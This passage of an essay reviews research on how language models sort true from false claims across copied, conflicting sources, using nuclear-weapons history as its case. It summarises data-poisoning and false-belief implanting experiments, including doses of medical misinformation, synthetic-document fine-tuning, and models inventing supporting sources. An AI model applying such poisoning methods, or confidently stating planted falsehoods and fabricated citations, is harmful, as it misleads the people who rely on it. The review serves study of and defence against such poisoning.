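A source that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.2, one at 70 percent has 0.85, and one at 50 percent has zero. The 90 percent source therefore outweighs two 70 percent sources that disagree with it, but not three. A source that is right 40 percent of the time has a negative weight, so a claim becomes slightly less likely to be true when that source asserts it. The rule assumes that sources are independent and that their reliabilities are known, and the open literature on nuclear weapons seldom meets either condition.

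### How shared mistakes reveal copying

A factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful authors may agree on the right answer without having read each other, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses this difference to calculate how likely it is that one source copied another. Suppose two sources are each wrong 20 percent of the time and have ten equally likely wrong answers to choose from. If they work independently, they give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2²/10, or 0.4 percent. If one copies 80 percent of its answers from the other, the probability is about 16 percent. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while each shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

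This requires the reader to know which answers are mistakes, which is what the reader was trying to find out. Dong and her co-authors therefore wrote a program that starts with a first guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate who copied whom and how accurate each source is. It then discounts the copies and votes again, repeating these steps until the results stabilize. They tried it on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer science books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A simple vote was right for 71 percent of the checked books. Weighting the stores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79 percent, discounting copies raised it to 83 percent, and doing both raised it to 87 percent.

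Being widely copied was not a sign of quality. A vote among only the ten most copied bookstores was right for 58 percent of the books. In a simulation with heavy copying, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring the copying did worse than a simple vote. Copies agree with each other, so a method that judges accuracy by agreement gives them too much weight.

Dong and colleagues also simulated how many falsifiers it would take to fool their program when there were 25 other sources, only five of them independent. Four falsifiers could get the program to accept a single falsehood if they were right about everything else and did not copy each other too exactly. Getting it to accept five falsehoods took more than 700. This is a problem for readers of a literature in which governments plant falsehoods, because a government may need only one falsehood to be believed and can surround it with true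 statements.

The bookstores were also an easier case. Each book had 19 listings on average, and anyone could check them against the cover. A claim about where the Pentagon once stored a weapon may have only three or four original sources. If they share a mistake, as they did about Iceland, their agreement looks like confirmation until somebody finds the right answer.

### When a model outperforms its sources

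A model can end up taking a vote among its sources without being programmed to. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a group of experts who all answer the same questions, and a model that learns to imitate the mixture of their answers perfectly. If the model answers by drawing at random from what it has learned, its average score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. But users can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the output favors the likeliest continuation. Near zero, the model nearly always gives the most common answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. If the experts tend to make different mistakes, the vote can beat every one of them, which the paper calls transcendence.

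"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" describes small models trained on records of online chess games. The three models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a level of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, probably those where some weak players blunder but most don't.

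The third model did not play better than the players it learned from. The moves in its training games were less varied, and the researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who does. Better players' mistakes may have more in common. Something similar could be true of errors in nuclear history, where the best outside researchers read the same few declassified documents and know each other's work, but nobody has measured this.

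The theory also covers authors who each know one subject and guess at random about the rest, because their guesses cancel out. In the open literature, though, an author writing outside his subject is more likely to repeat what he has read than to guess. Suppose 40 percent of authors name the right country for a weapon, 45 percent have copied the same wrong one, and the rest name various other countries. A model that imitates these authors perfectly is right 40 percent of the time at normal temperature but always wrong at low temperature, because it then gives only the most common answer.

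Zhang and colleagues said they had shown only the removal of errors and had no evidence of new reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalization, which it studies using simulated experts who write about invented facts. Selection matters most for a literature with many unreliable authors, because a model that can pick the right expert for a question doesn't need that expert to be in the majority.

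### The limits of adding more voices

Sources can share mistakes without copying, for example because they relied on the same document or made the same natural assumption. Several papers from 2026 work out how much this costs. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that *n* sources whose answers have a correlation of *γ* are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

independent ones, judged by how steady their vote is. With a correlation of 0.3, nine sources are worth about 2.6, and no number of them is ever worth more than 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit for groups of AI models and compares such a group to an echo chamber.

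Correlation among sources, by itself, only means that a majority vote needs more sources to become accurate. Adding sources doesn't help on questions where the typical source is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose sources are right 77.5 percent of the time on four-fifths of questions, but a shared myth lowers that to 40 percent on the remaining fifth. Their overall accuracy is 70 percent. The majority of a thousand such sources will be right on nearly all of the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all of the others, so it will be right about 80 percent of the time, and adding more sources won't change that. A larger number of sources also makes the majority look more convincing, even on the questions it gets wrong.

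Crowds beat individuals when their members make partly independent errors, which averaging cancels, according to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026). Asking several models instead of one may therefore help less if they were trained on much the same text, because such models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

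Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimated a median correlation of 1.00 between a model's repeated judgments of the same item. Getting the same answer about a nuclear claim three times therefore adds hardly any information to the first answer.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

A model might tend to favor the truth even when the corpus is evenly divided between true and false claims. The truth could be easier to learn because one true rule explains many examples, while the model has to memorize unrelated mistakes one by one. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) looked for this effect by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model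 that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability.

When the mistakes were random, the largest of the main set of models gave the correct solution 59 percent of the time. When the mistakes all followed one false rule, it did so about 49 percent of the time, no better than if it had matched how often each answer appeared in the training data. The model then favored whichever answer was more common. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the examples, the model ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72 percent of comparisons, and this rose to 90 percent when the rule supplied 80 percent of the examples. The difference between random and consistent mistakes persisted in models of up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which are still far smaller than commercial models.

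Krestnikov concluded that training offers no built-in "truth compass." He also withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper, including that models favor the truth because it compresses better, after his own control experiments failed to support them. The truth did gain some advantage over one consistent false rule, for reasons he couldn't explain. The evidence therefore suggests only that training on contradictory text can slightly reduce scattered errors, while a consistent false account may survive. Copying has left many consistent errors in the open literature.

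### What silence does to a consensus

All of these methods, including Dong and colleagues' program, ignore a source on any question it does not answer. This is harmless when the sources that do not answer are much like those that do, but in the nuclear literature the sources that do not answer are the best informed.

Suppose twelve people have views on whether the United States once kept weapons at a certain base. Eight have seen the records and know that it did not. The other four have only an old newspaper story that says it did, and three of them believe it. If everyone could publish, the count would be nine to three against the story. Because the eight are not allowed to comment, the published count is a misleading three to one in favor. Readers cannot infer anything about the base from the silence of the eight, who would have kept quiet either way.

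Weighting sources by reliability cannot correct for an insider's silence. Under the log-odds rule, one insider who is right 99 percent of the time outweighs five outsiders who are each right 70 percent of the time and all disagree with her. But if she says nothing, the rule has only the outsiders' claims to count, and they appear unanimous.

A model may also wrongly apply expectations from other subjects. In medicine, a popular claim that no expert has contradicted for twenty years has been tested to some degree. A nuclear claim isn't tested when officials with security clearances simply don't comment on it, so a model that has learned from the rest of its corpus to trust uncontradicted claims would be too confident about nuclear ones.

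An author's reliability on facts that anyone can check may not carry over to facts that are still secret. Officials are allowed to discuss facts they know are unclassified, so the literature on those subjects contains informed corrections, and authors have had a chance to fix their mistakes. A model could learn from those subjects that an author is right 90 percent of the time and apply the same figure to the author's claims about secret facts, which nobody has corrected.

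### Learning which authors tell the truth

A model might not need true claims to be in the majority if it could recognize the kind of author who tends to be right. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models learn to separate truth from falsehood this way. Recognizing the author helps a model predict text, because an encyclopedia and a conspiracy website will continue the same sentence differently. If truthful authors share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, the model can group them into a "truthful persona" and produce what that persona would write about a new subject.

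The researchers tested the idea on Alpaca, an early question-answering model. They trained it further on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the other questions, which covered unrelated subjects. The share of answers that human judges rated truthful rose from 32 to 58 percent. Training on false answers cut it to 7 percent. The true answers contained no information about the new subjects, so the extra training seems to have changed which previously learned claims the model tended to repeat.

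Their second experiment shows when this fails. They trained small models on equations by invented authors, using invented operators that each had a true and a false meaning. In one version, some authors were reliable about every operator and others about none. The model gave true answers for a reliable author even on an operator that author had never used. In the other version, each author was reliable about some operators and unreliable about others, with little overlap between authors. The most reliable of the new authors happened to resemble one who was wrong about the remaining operator, and the model gave false answers for that new author.

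*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that tracks whether a passage has been truthful so far can then predict the rest of it better. In the paper's simplified setting, this reduces the uncertainty of each prediction by up to one bit when half of the passages are true. A very small model trained on such data developed an internal signal that separated true passages from false ones. However, "true" in that experiment meant only the most frequent answer in training, so if a myth appeared more often than the facts, the signal would mark the myth as true.

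This approach should work fairly well on cranks and swindlers. Writing that promotes red mercury probably resembles writing that promotes other frauds, and a model's training data contains plenty of both. But the more serious mistakes in nuclear history came from people with every mark of a truthful author. Three experts made the wrong guess about Iceland, and Samuel Cohen believed in red mercury despite his expertise. A government that plants a false document will also try to make it look like the work of a truthful author.

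The literature also resembles the version of the equation experiment in which the model failed. A historian may be excellent on where bombs were stored but poor on physics, and a physicist the reverse. Joshi and colleagues add that, under their hypothesis, a model could not generalize to settings where it had seen no true statements. If everything published about a secret is wrong, knowing which authors are usually truthful will not give a model the right answer.

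### Checking a claim against established science

Claims about nature have to fit with everything else known about it. A model that has learned physics from textbooks, with their thousands of independent authors and worked examples, could in principle reject a claim that conflicts with that physics. This check does not depend on who makes the claim or how many sources repeat it, so neither copying nor official silence directly interferes with it.

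To do this, a model has to work something out instead of recalling a common answer, and models can differ greatly in how well they do that. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK." In ten trials, it answered "two" or "three." DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. The training text for both models presumably contained little about the question.

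Consistency with science is still a weak test on its own. It can show that a claim is false but not that it is true, because many false claims break no law of nature. It can't test claims about human decisions, such as whether a bomb was in Iceland or on Iwo Jima, because physics allows both. Other kinds of consistency can help with those claims, such as whether dates match, but the experts who guessed Iceland mistook a partial match for a perfect one. A model that has already learned their conclusion might make the same mistake.

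Checking a technical claim may also depend on details that nobody has published, so the model would be comparing one uncertain claim with others. A set of claims can agree with one another perfectly and still be wrong, as Krestnikov's false rule illustrates.

### Asking why a source would say it

What a statement is worth as evidence depends on how much likelier the source would be to make it if it were true. In symbols, hearing the statement multiplies the odds that it is true by

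P(source says it, if true) / P(source says it, if false).

The strength of a claim as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. A swindler would praise red mercury whether or not it existed, so the ratio is about one and his praise is not evidence that it exists. In 1995 the US government admitted in a letter to Denmark that it had kept nuclear weapons at Thule. It had little reason to invent weapons that would embarrass both governments, so the ratio was high and the letter was credible, even though earlier official statements had been false.

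Officials who strictly follow the no-comment rule stay silent whether a claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio for their silence is exactly one, and a model that had learned this would give the lack of a denial no weight. The Pentagon's denial about Iceland is harder to interpret. A government that had never put weapons there might well say so, but one that had secretly done so would also have a motive to deny it. The denial therefore deserved some weight, but less than one from a source with no such motive.

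Models are trained on a great deal of writing about why people lie, boast and keep quiet, so they have the material to reason about a source's motives. But they may not know who first made a particular claim, when, and what that person stood to gain. A claim that has passed through ten websites without attribution no longer carries this information, though retrieval can restore some of it by fetching the original document. A capable liar will also anticipate this reasoning and arrange for a falsehood to come from someone with no apparent motive. Dong and colleagues described even their falsifiers only by error rates and copying habits, so their calculation cannot distinguish a liar from someone who is honestly mistaken.

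### Why models state errors with confidence

A model that cannot sort a set of claims could at least admit it. Kalai and colleagues explain why models often fail to do so and instead hallucinate, which means producing plausible falsehoods with confidence. Their explanation starts with sorting. They imagine a test in which half of the examples are valid statements and half are random plausible errors, and they use the probability that a model gives each statement to classify it as valid or not. They then prove that

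generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cutoff used for sorting. The last two terms are small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right and the model is well calibrated, which ordinary text prediction encourages. Such a model must then produce errors about matters on which it cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones.

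Facts that follow no pattern are the hardest for a model to learn. For example, one person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's. The paper shows that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A model should have similar difficulty with a date that appears only in a single declassified memo about a storage site.

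The proof assumes training text without errors, so it describes the best case. The paper discusses false text only briefly, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out," as a likely source of further errors. For nuclear claims, these errors may come from repetition. If fifty websites have copied a mistake, it is no longer rare in the training text, and the model will reproduce it reliably. Calibration does not help, because text prediction matches a model's confidence to how often a claim appears in documents. If 90 percent of the documents on a question repeat a mistake, a perfectly trained model is 90 percent sure of it.

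Post-training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a guess might be right but a blank always scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who choose the highest-scoring models will therefore tend to choose models that guess.

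"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model should answer only when it is more than *t* sure, a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75 percent the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is 60 percent sure should expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, by answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

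In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried this on four leading models of the time, using 4,326 factual questions. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. It helped to have the model answer each question twice and give no answer if the two disagreed. This catches guesses, which vary between attempts, but it would miss a copied falsehood that the model has learned well enough to repeat.

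*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats abstention as a trade-off between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing an answer to a wide range of questions, since a system that always abstains never hallucinates but is useless. To find the right balance for a subject, developers have to know which of the model's answers were wrong. They mostly lack an answer key for disputed nuclear claims, so they would have to teach a model caution on other subjects and hope that it carries over.

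## Experiments on training with false text

In subjects other than nuclear weapons, researchers have written a falsehood, added a known amount of it to a model's training text, and compared the result with a model that never saw it. Because they know which claim is false, they can check whether the model repeats it. Nobody can remove one nuclear myth from the open literature and retrain a commercial model to see what changes. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text. The falsehood then comes last and makes up a large share of the new text, so it may have more effect than the same documents would if they were scattered through a whole corpus.

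### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA, published in 2021, tested models for falsehoods they had picked up by imitating human text in ordinary training. The best model Lin and colleagues tested, the largest GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful. The model's answers were both true and informative on 21 percent of the questions, compared with 87 percent for the person. A multiple-choice version comes closer to measuring sorting ability because it compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false answers. No model did significantly better than chance on that version.

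Newer models have done much better. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, scored about 85 percent when it rewrote its answers using retrieved documents. This model is far smaller than the largest GPT-3, so the early link between size and falsehood doesn't hold across generations. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-3 had no documents to consult. The questions and their answers have also been online since 2021, so newer models may have learned them.

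Many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA are old and widely copied, like the errors in the nuclear literature. But Lin and colleagues could cite a public source, such as a Wikipedia page, for the right answer to every question. The higher scores therefore suggest that models can learn to reject publicly refuted myths, but they are much weaker evidence that models can learn to reject a mistake nobody has corrected.

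### Small amounts of medical misinformation

In 2025 Daniel Alber and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* on how little false text it takes to damage a model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the risks of medical AI, reports that they put medical misinformation into 0.001 percent of a training dataset and that harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8 percent. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency, concludes that even a small amount of misinformation can produce models that endanger patients.

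The damaged models scored as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would not have noticed the damage. The researchers caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content by comparing the models' output with biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. About four in five of the alarms from this check were correct.

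A similar check for nuclear claims would need a similar database, which the no-comment rule makes hard to build.

The dose is harder to apply to nuclear weapons literature. A model's answer to a narrow question probably depends more on how much of the writing about that question is false than on how much of the whole corpus is false, so even one part in 100,000 may not be negligible. Everything ever published about where the United States kept bombs in the 1950s may amount to less than that share of a modern corpus, and a few dozen copied articles could be most of what a model reads about one base. Alber's falsehoods had an effect even though the medical literature is huge and mostly sound.

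### How deeply a false claim takes hold

A model trained on a false claim might repeat it when asked directly, yet give other answers as if the claim had never been in its training text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far such claims affect a model's other answers. For each of 24 false claims, they described a world in which the claim was true and had another model turn the description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Each document was about 500 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads). They mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the result, one claim at a time.

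The claims varied in plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were about earlier events or were subtle technical falsehoods. The claims the researchers called egregious, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

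The researchers then tested whether the false claim influenced the model's responses to tasks that didn't mention it. After training a model on the false claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Apart from the egregious claims, most falsehoods persisted through these tests. Telling the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles made only a slight difference.

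In tests on Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, longer reasoning hardly reduced agreement with the planted claims either, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. In one answer it wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Larger models were no more resistant to the false claims than smaller ones, and on some tests adopted them more strongly.

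Claims that contradict basic knowledge partly resisted implanting. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text containing it. Such claims also needed more varied training text. Agreement with one was 80 percent after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50 percent when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents for the same number of training steps.

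For the plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones. Many errors in nuclear history spread this way, through copies of a few originals. Copying may still limit the damage. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of a single text, it did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but it applied the claim much less in related tasks. A model that had read fifty copies of a mistake about a storage site might therefore repeat it when asked about the site, but be less likely to use it when reasoning about something else.

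The experiments differ from the nuclear literature most in quantity. The planted claims usually took hold at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and few mistakes about nuclear history can have appeared in that many. The planted documents also fully agreed with one another, while published accounts of a real event tend to differ in details. But most of the planted claims had to displace something the model already knew. A claim that bombs were at a certain base in 1956 may have nothing to displace, which makes it more like the claim about Indonesia.

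False claims took hold more easily when they were plausible. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to a false claim before training accounted for around 60 percent of the variation in how well the claim took hold. Claims that contradict elementary physics are therefore less likely to take hold than the errors that experts make, which are usually plausible. The 1999 guess about Iceland would probably have been easy to implant.

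### Looking for the falsehood inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal which of its claims are false even when its answers don't. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained a simple classifier to tell true claims from false ones by that activity. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. These plausible historical claims are the kind a nuclear historian would most want it to catch.

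*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used a different method, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. When Qwen3-8B processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" tended to appear. After the researchers used 10,000 documents to train the model to accept one false claim, these words mostly disappeared for that claim, but the model still registered other false claims as false. A model that has learned one error may therefore still be able to sort other claims correctly.

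Models trained on a single false claim also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up mineral called orrenite. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not noticeably change, much as Alber's team had found in medicine.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model to accept new claims from its prompt, using documents about thousands of false claims, with each document introduced by a note stating the claim. This model made up authorities to support a false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. Models trained on one claim also invent supporting details. This would be a serious problem for a novice who follows the usual advice to check the source and asks a model where a nuclear claim comes from, because the model might supply a source that does not exist.

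### From a wrong answer to a wrong decision

Testing a model only on the falsified fact can miss much of the harm. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin," using 1,000 statements for each country, and trained matching models on the same amount of true text. On direct questions, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time.

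The researchers then had each model help a simple program find the capital among eight city cards. The program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about a group of four cities, and chose the card that best fitted the answers. Training on false text raised the share of games in which the program chose the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, so the models had evidently not lost all knowledge of the true capital. But the training also led to other wrong choices. One model's accuracy fell from 88.1 to 61.7 percent, and less than half of that drop came from choosing the false capital.

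Correcting a model trained on false statements did not reliably undo the harm. In one set of runs, false statements had replaced the true ones, and the researchers then trained the model on the truth until it preferred the right capital at least 96 percent of the time. Its accuracy in the card game was 10.8 percent, slightly worse than chance. A model given the same corrections without the earlier false training scored 88.4 percent. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually do in published writing, accuracy after correction was 82.7 percent.

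Errors also persisted when later training did not correct them. Tian and Rizoiu continued training misled models on text that left out the affected countries, and the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Official silence about a nuclear error leaves a model in a similar position, because later text on other subjects does not correct the error.

Their other experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages based on the posts, which made up 1.76 percent of its new training text. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral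 text, then asked all the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

The copies trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts. A further test showed that the wording alone could produce the false claim. When passages gave the correct count of 24 but called the charges "arrests for arson," 58 percent of answers still asserted arson arrests.

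Nuclear errors can also change like this as they spread, as the Iceland story did in the newspapers. A model might learn the outline of such a story and repeat it with a new date or weapon, so a test of nuclear claims would have to cover the outline as well as the details. But the bushfire result is rough evidence, because it comes from one family of claims and three training runs, in which the number of false answers ranged from two to eight out of 12.

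### Whether models learn to trust better sources

A reader who knows that a source is usually right will learn more from it, and a model might do the same during training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia 2.8B, an open research model. They gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and put one of two random strings in front of each alias's definition to represent its source. The training text also contained questions and answers about the aliases, which always agreed with one source's definitions and always contradicted the other's.

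The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases from both sources, this time without questions and answers. All of the new definitions were correct, but the model's answers to later questions about the new aliases showed that it had learned more from the source that had been reliable before. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

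This is the most hopeful result for sorting, because the model learned which source to trust without being told. However, in a variation where the good source was right 95 percent of the time and the bad source was wrong 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed the good source's occasional errors more than the bad source's occasional truths. A model that learned this way would probably accept a rare mistake by three respected historians over a correct remark from a crank.

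The model also seemed to keep no record of the source that it could use later. When it answered a question about an alias, the researchers could not tell from its internal activity which source had defined the alias. If commercial models learn this way, a source's reputation could affect which claims they absorb, even though they could not later identify a claim's source.

The model may have mainly learned to discount the bad source, rather than to trust the good one. On one direct question, it did better with definitions from a source it had never seen than with those from the reliable source. The researchers could not explain this result, which did not occur when they combined the two stages of training.

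A later experiment with realistic documents found little sign of such an effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none, and the model adopted the false claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday words did reduce how much the model adopted the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

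These results don't necessarily conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model thousands of examples in which one source proved right and the other wrong. In the later experiment, the only cue to reliability was the general reputation of places like Stanford, and the documents all supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between a good source and a bad one.

The nuclear literature gives a model fewer chances to learn which sources are reliable than the alias experiment did, where the questions and answers exposed the bad source. Later declassification could do the same for claims about a secret, but most secrets haven't been declassified. A model could still learn from other subjects that a certain institute is careful, but the results with rewritten documents suggest that this would make little difference when every account the model reads repeats the same mistake.

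### When the text says that the claim is false

Much of the current published writing about red mercury aims to debunk it. A model trained on this writing is repeatedly exposed to the false claim alongside a denial, and its ability to tell reliable claims from erroneous ones depends partly on whether it also learns the denial.

Slocum and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by putting a warning at the top of each false document that it was "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. Neither warning much reduced the model's belief in claims that were at all plausible, though both weakened its belief in egregious ones. Drawing more attention to the warning didn't help, even when it described the document as coming from "Makebelievistan." The model could understand the warnings,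 since it easily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy.

A likely explanation is that the model still has to predict every word of the false document after the warning, and nothing in that process requires it to keep the claim out of what it says elsewhere. The researchers found one way to keep the two separate, which was to put the false claims into conversations and instruct the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer repeated the claims. They suggest that it had learned the claims as part of a role, so its ordinary answers were unaffected.

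A debunking article, unlike a false document with a warning on top, usually argues against the claim throughout and says what is true, so a model trained on it has to predict the rebuttal too. The bushfire experiment is some evidence that this works better than a warning, since models trained on corrected posts asserted arson arrests in only 3 of 36 answers. But the two experiments used different models and amounts of text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

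The form of the denial may also matter. gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, ran a small fine-tuning experiment in 2026 and found that models mostly ignored the sentence "The document below is false." Attributing the document to a well-known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny it, significantly reduced their belief in the claim. He kept the denials at roughly the same length, so length does not explain the effect of the expert's denial. He suggests that models respond better to denials in forms they have often seen.

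If that holds up, red mercury is again an unusually easy case, because credible experts have denounced it by name. Norris's correction about Iceland also came from a credible expert, but it is in a separate document from the original announcement, so a model has to connect the two.

Chatbots outside the laboratory have also repeated a false claim despite a plain denial in its source. In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team uploaded two fake studies of an invented disease, bixonimania, to a preprint server. *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the text said "this entire paper is made up." Chatbots still warned people about the disease. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot was already referring to it in April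 2024. Copilot can search the web, and so soon after the upload it may well have fetched the papers instead of learning about them in training. In that case, the denial was in its input when it answered.

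## Experiments on finding errors and judging sources

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false law of gravity. The model used the law to solve problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text containing it, so a model that repeats a false claim may still reject it when asked to judge it. Researchers have tested this kind of judgment by giving models papers, conflicting passages or news claims with known errors. Some of these errors are visible in the text, such as a step in a proof that does not follow, while others can be discovered only from a correction elsewhere. Models have become much better at catching visible errors, but they often miss the others unless someone gives them the correction.

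### Choosing between two versions of a result

An early success came from neuroscience. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each question paired a real abstract with a copy that reported a different result. Neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real and rated their confidence. For the models, the researchers calculated each version's perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to the model. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is

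exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token after reading the earlier ones. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the size of the gap counted as its confidence.

The models beat the neuroscientists, and a model with extra training on neuroscience papers did even better. Like the experts, the models were more often right when they were confident. The task was to pick the true version of each abstract from two plausible ones, which is close to the ability needed to sort claims in the nuclear literature.

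How the models chose is less clear. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backward also excelled at BrainBench. Their success suggests that a model can do well by learning what results in a field usually look like, without reasoning as a neuroscientist would. That works as long as the true answer is typical. A model that had to choose between Iceland and Chichi Jima in 1999 might well have wrongly picked Iceland, because it was a NATO member with an American air base.

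Models did worse at judging untested ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers, including how likely each idea was to be true. Leading models that rated the same ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists. A much smaller model did up to 27 percent better after training on the scientists' ratings. These ratings are expert opinions, so they don't establish which ideas are true.

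Expert labels also helped in an older experiment on climate misinformation. *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models*, a Science News article, describes how the communications researcher Erik Nisbet and his colleagues had models sort paragraphs from climate-skeptic websites into five types, such as "climate impacts are not bad." A version of GPT-3.5 trained on about 26,000 labeled paragraphs scored 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for the newer GPT-4o without that training. All the paragraphs were misleading, so the experiment tested whether models could identify types of falsehood, not whether they could tell falsehood from truth. Both experiments also needed experts who were free to share their judgments, which the best-informed experts on nuclear weapons are not free to do.

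### Finding errors in published papers

Two numbers describe how well a checker finds errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct:

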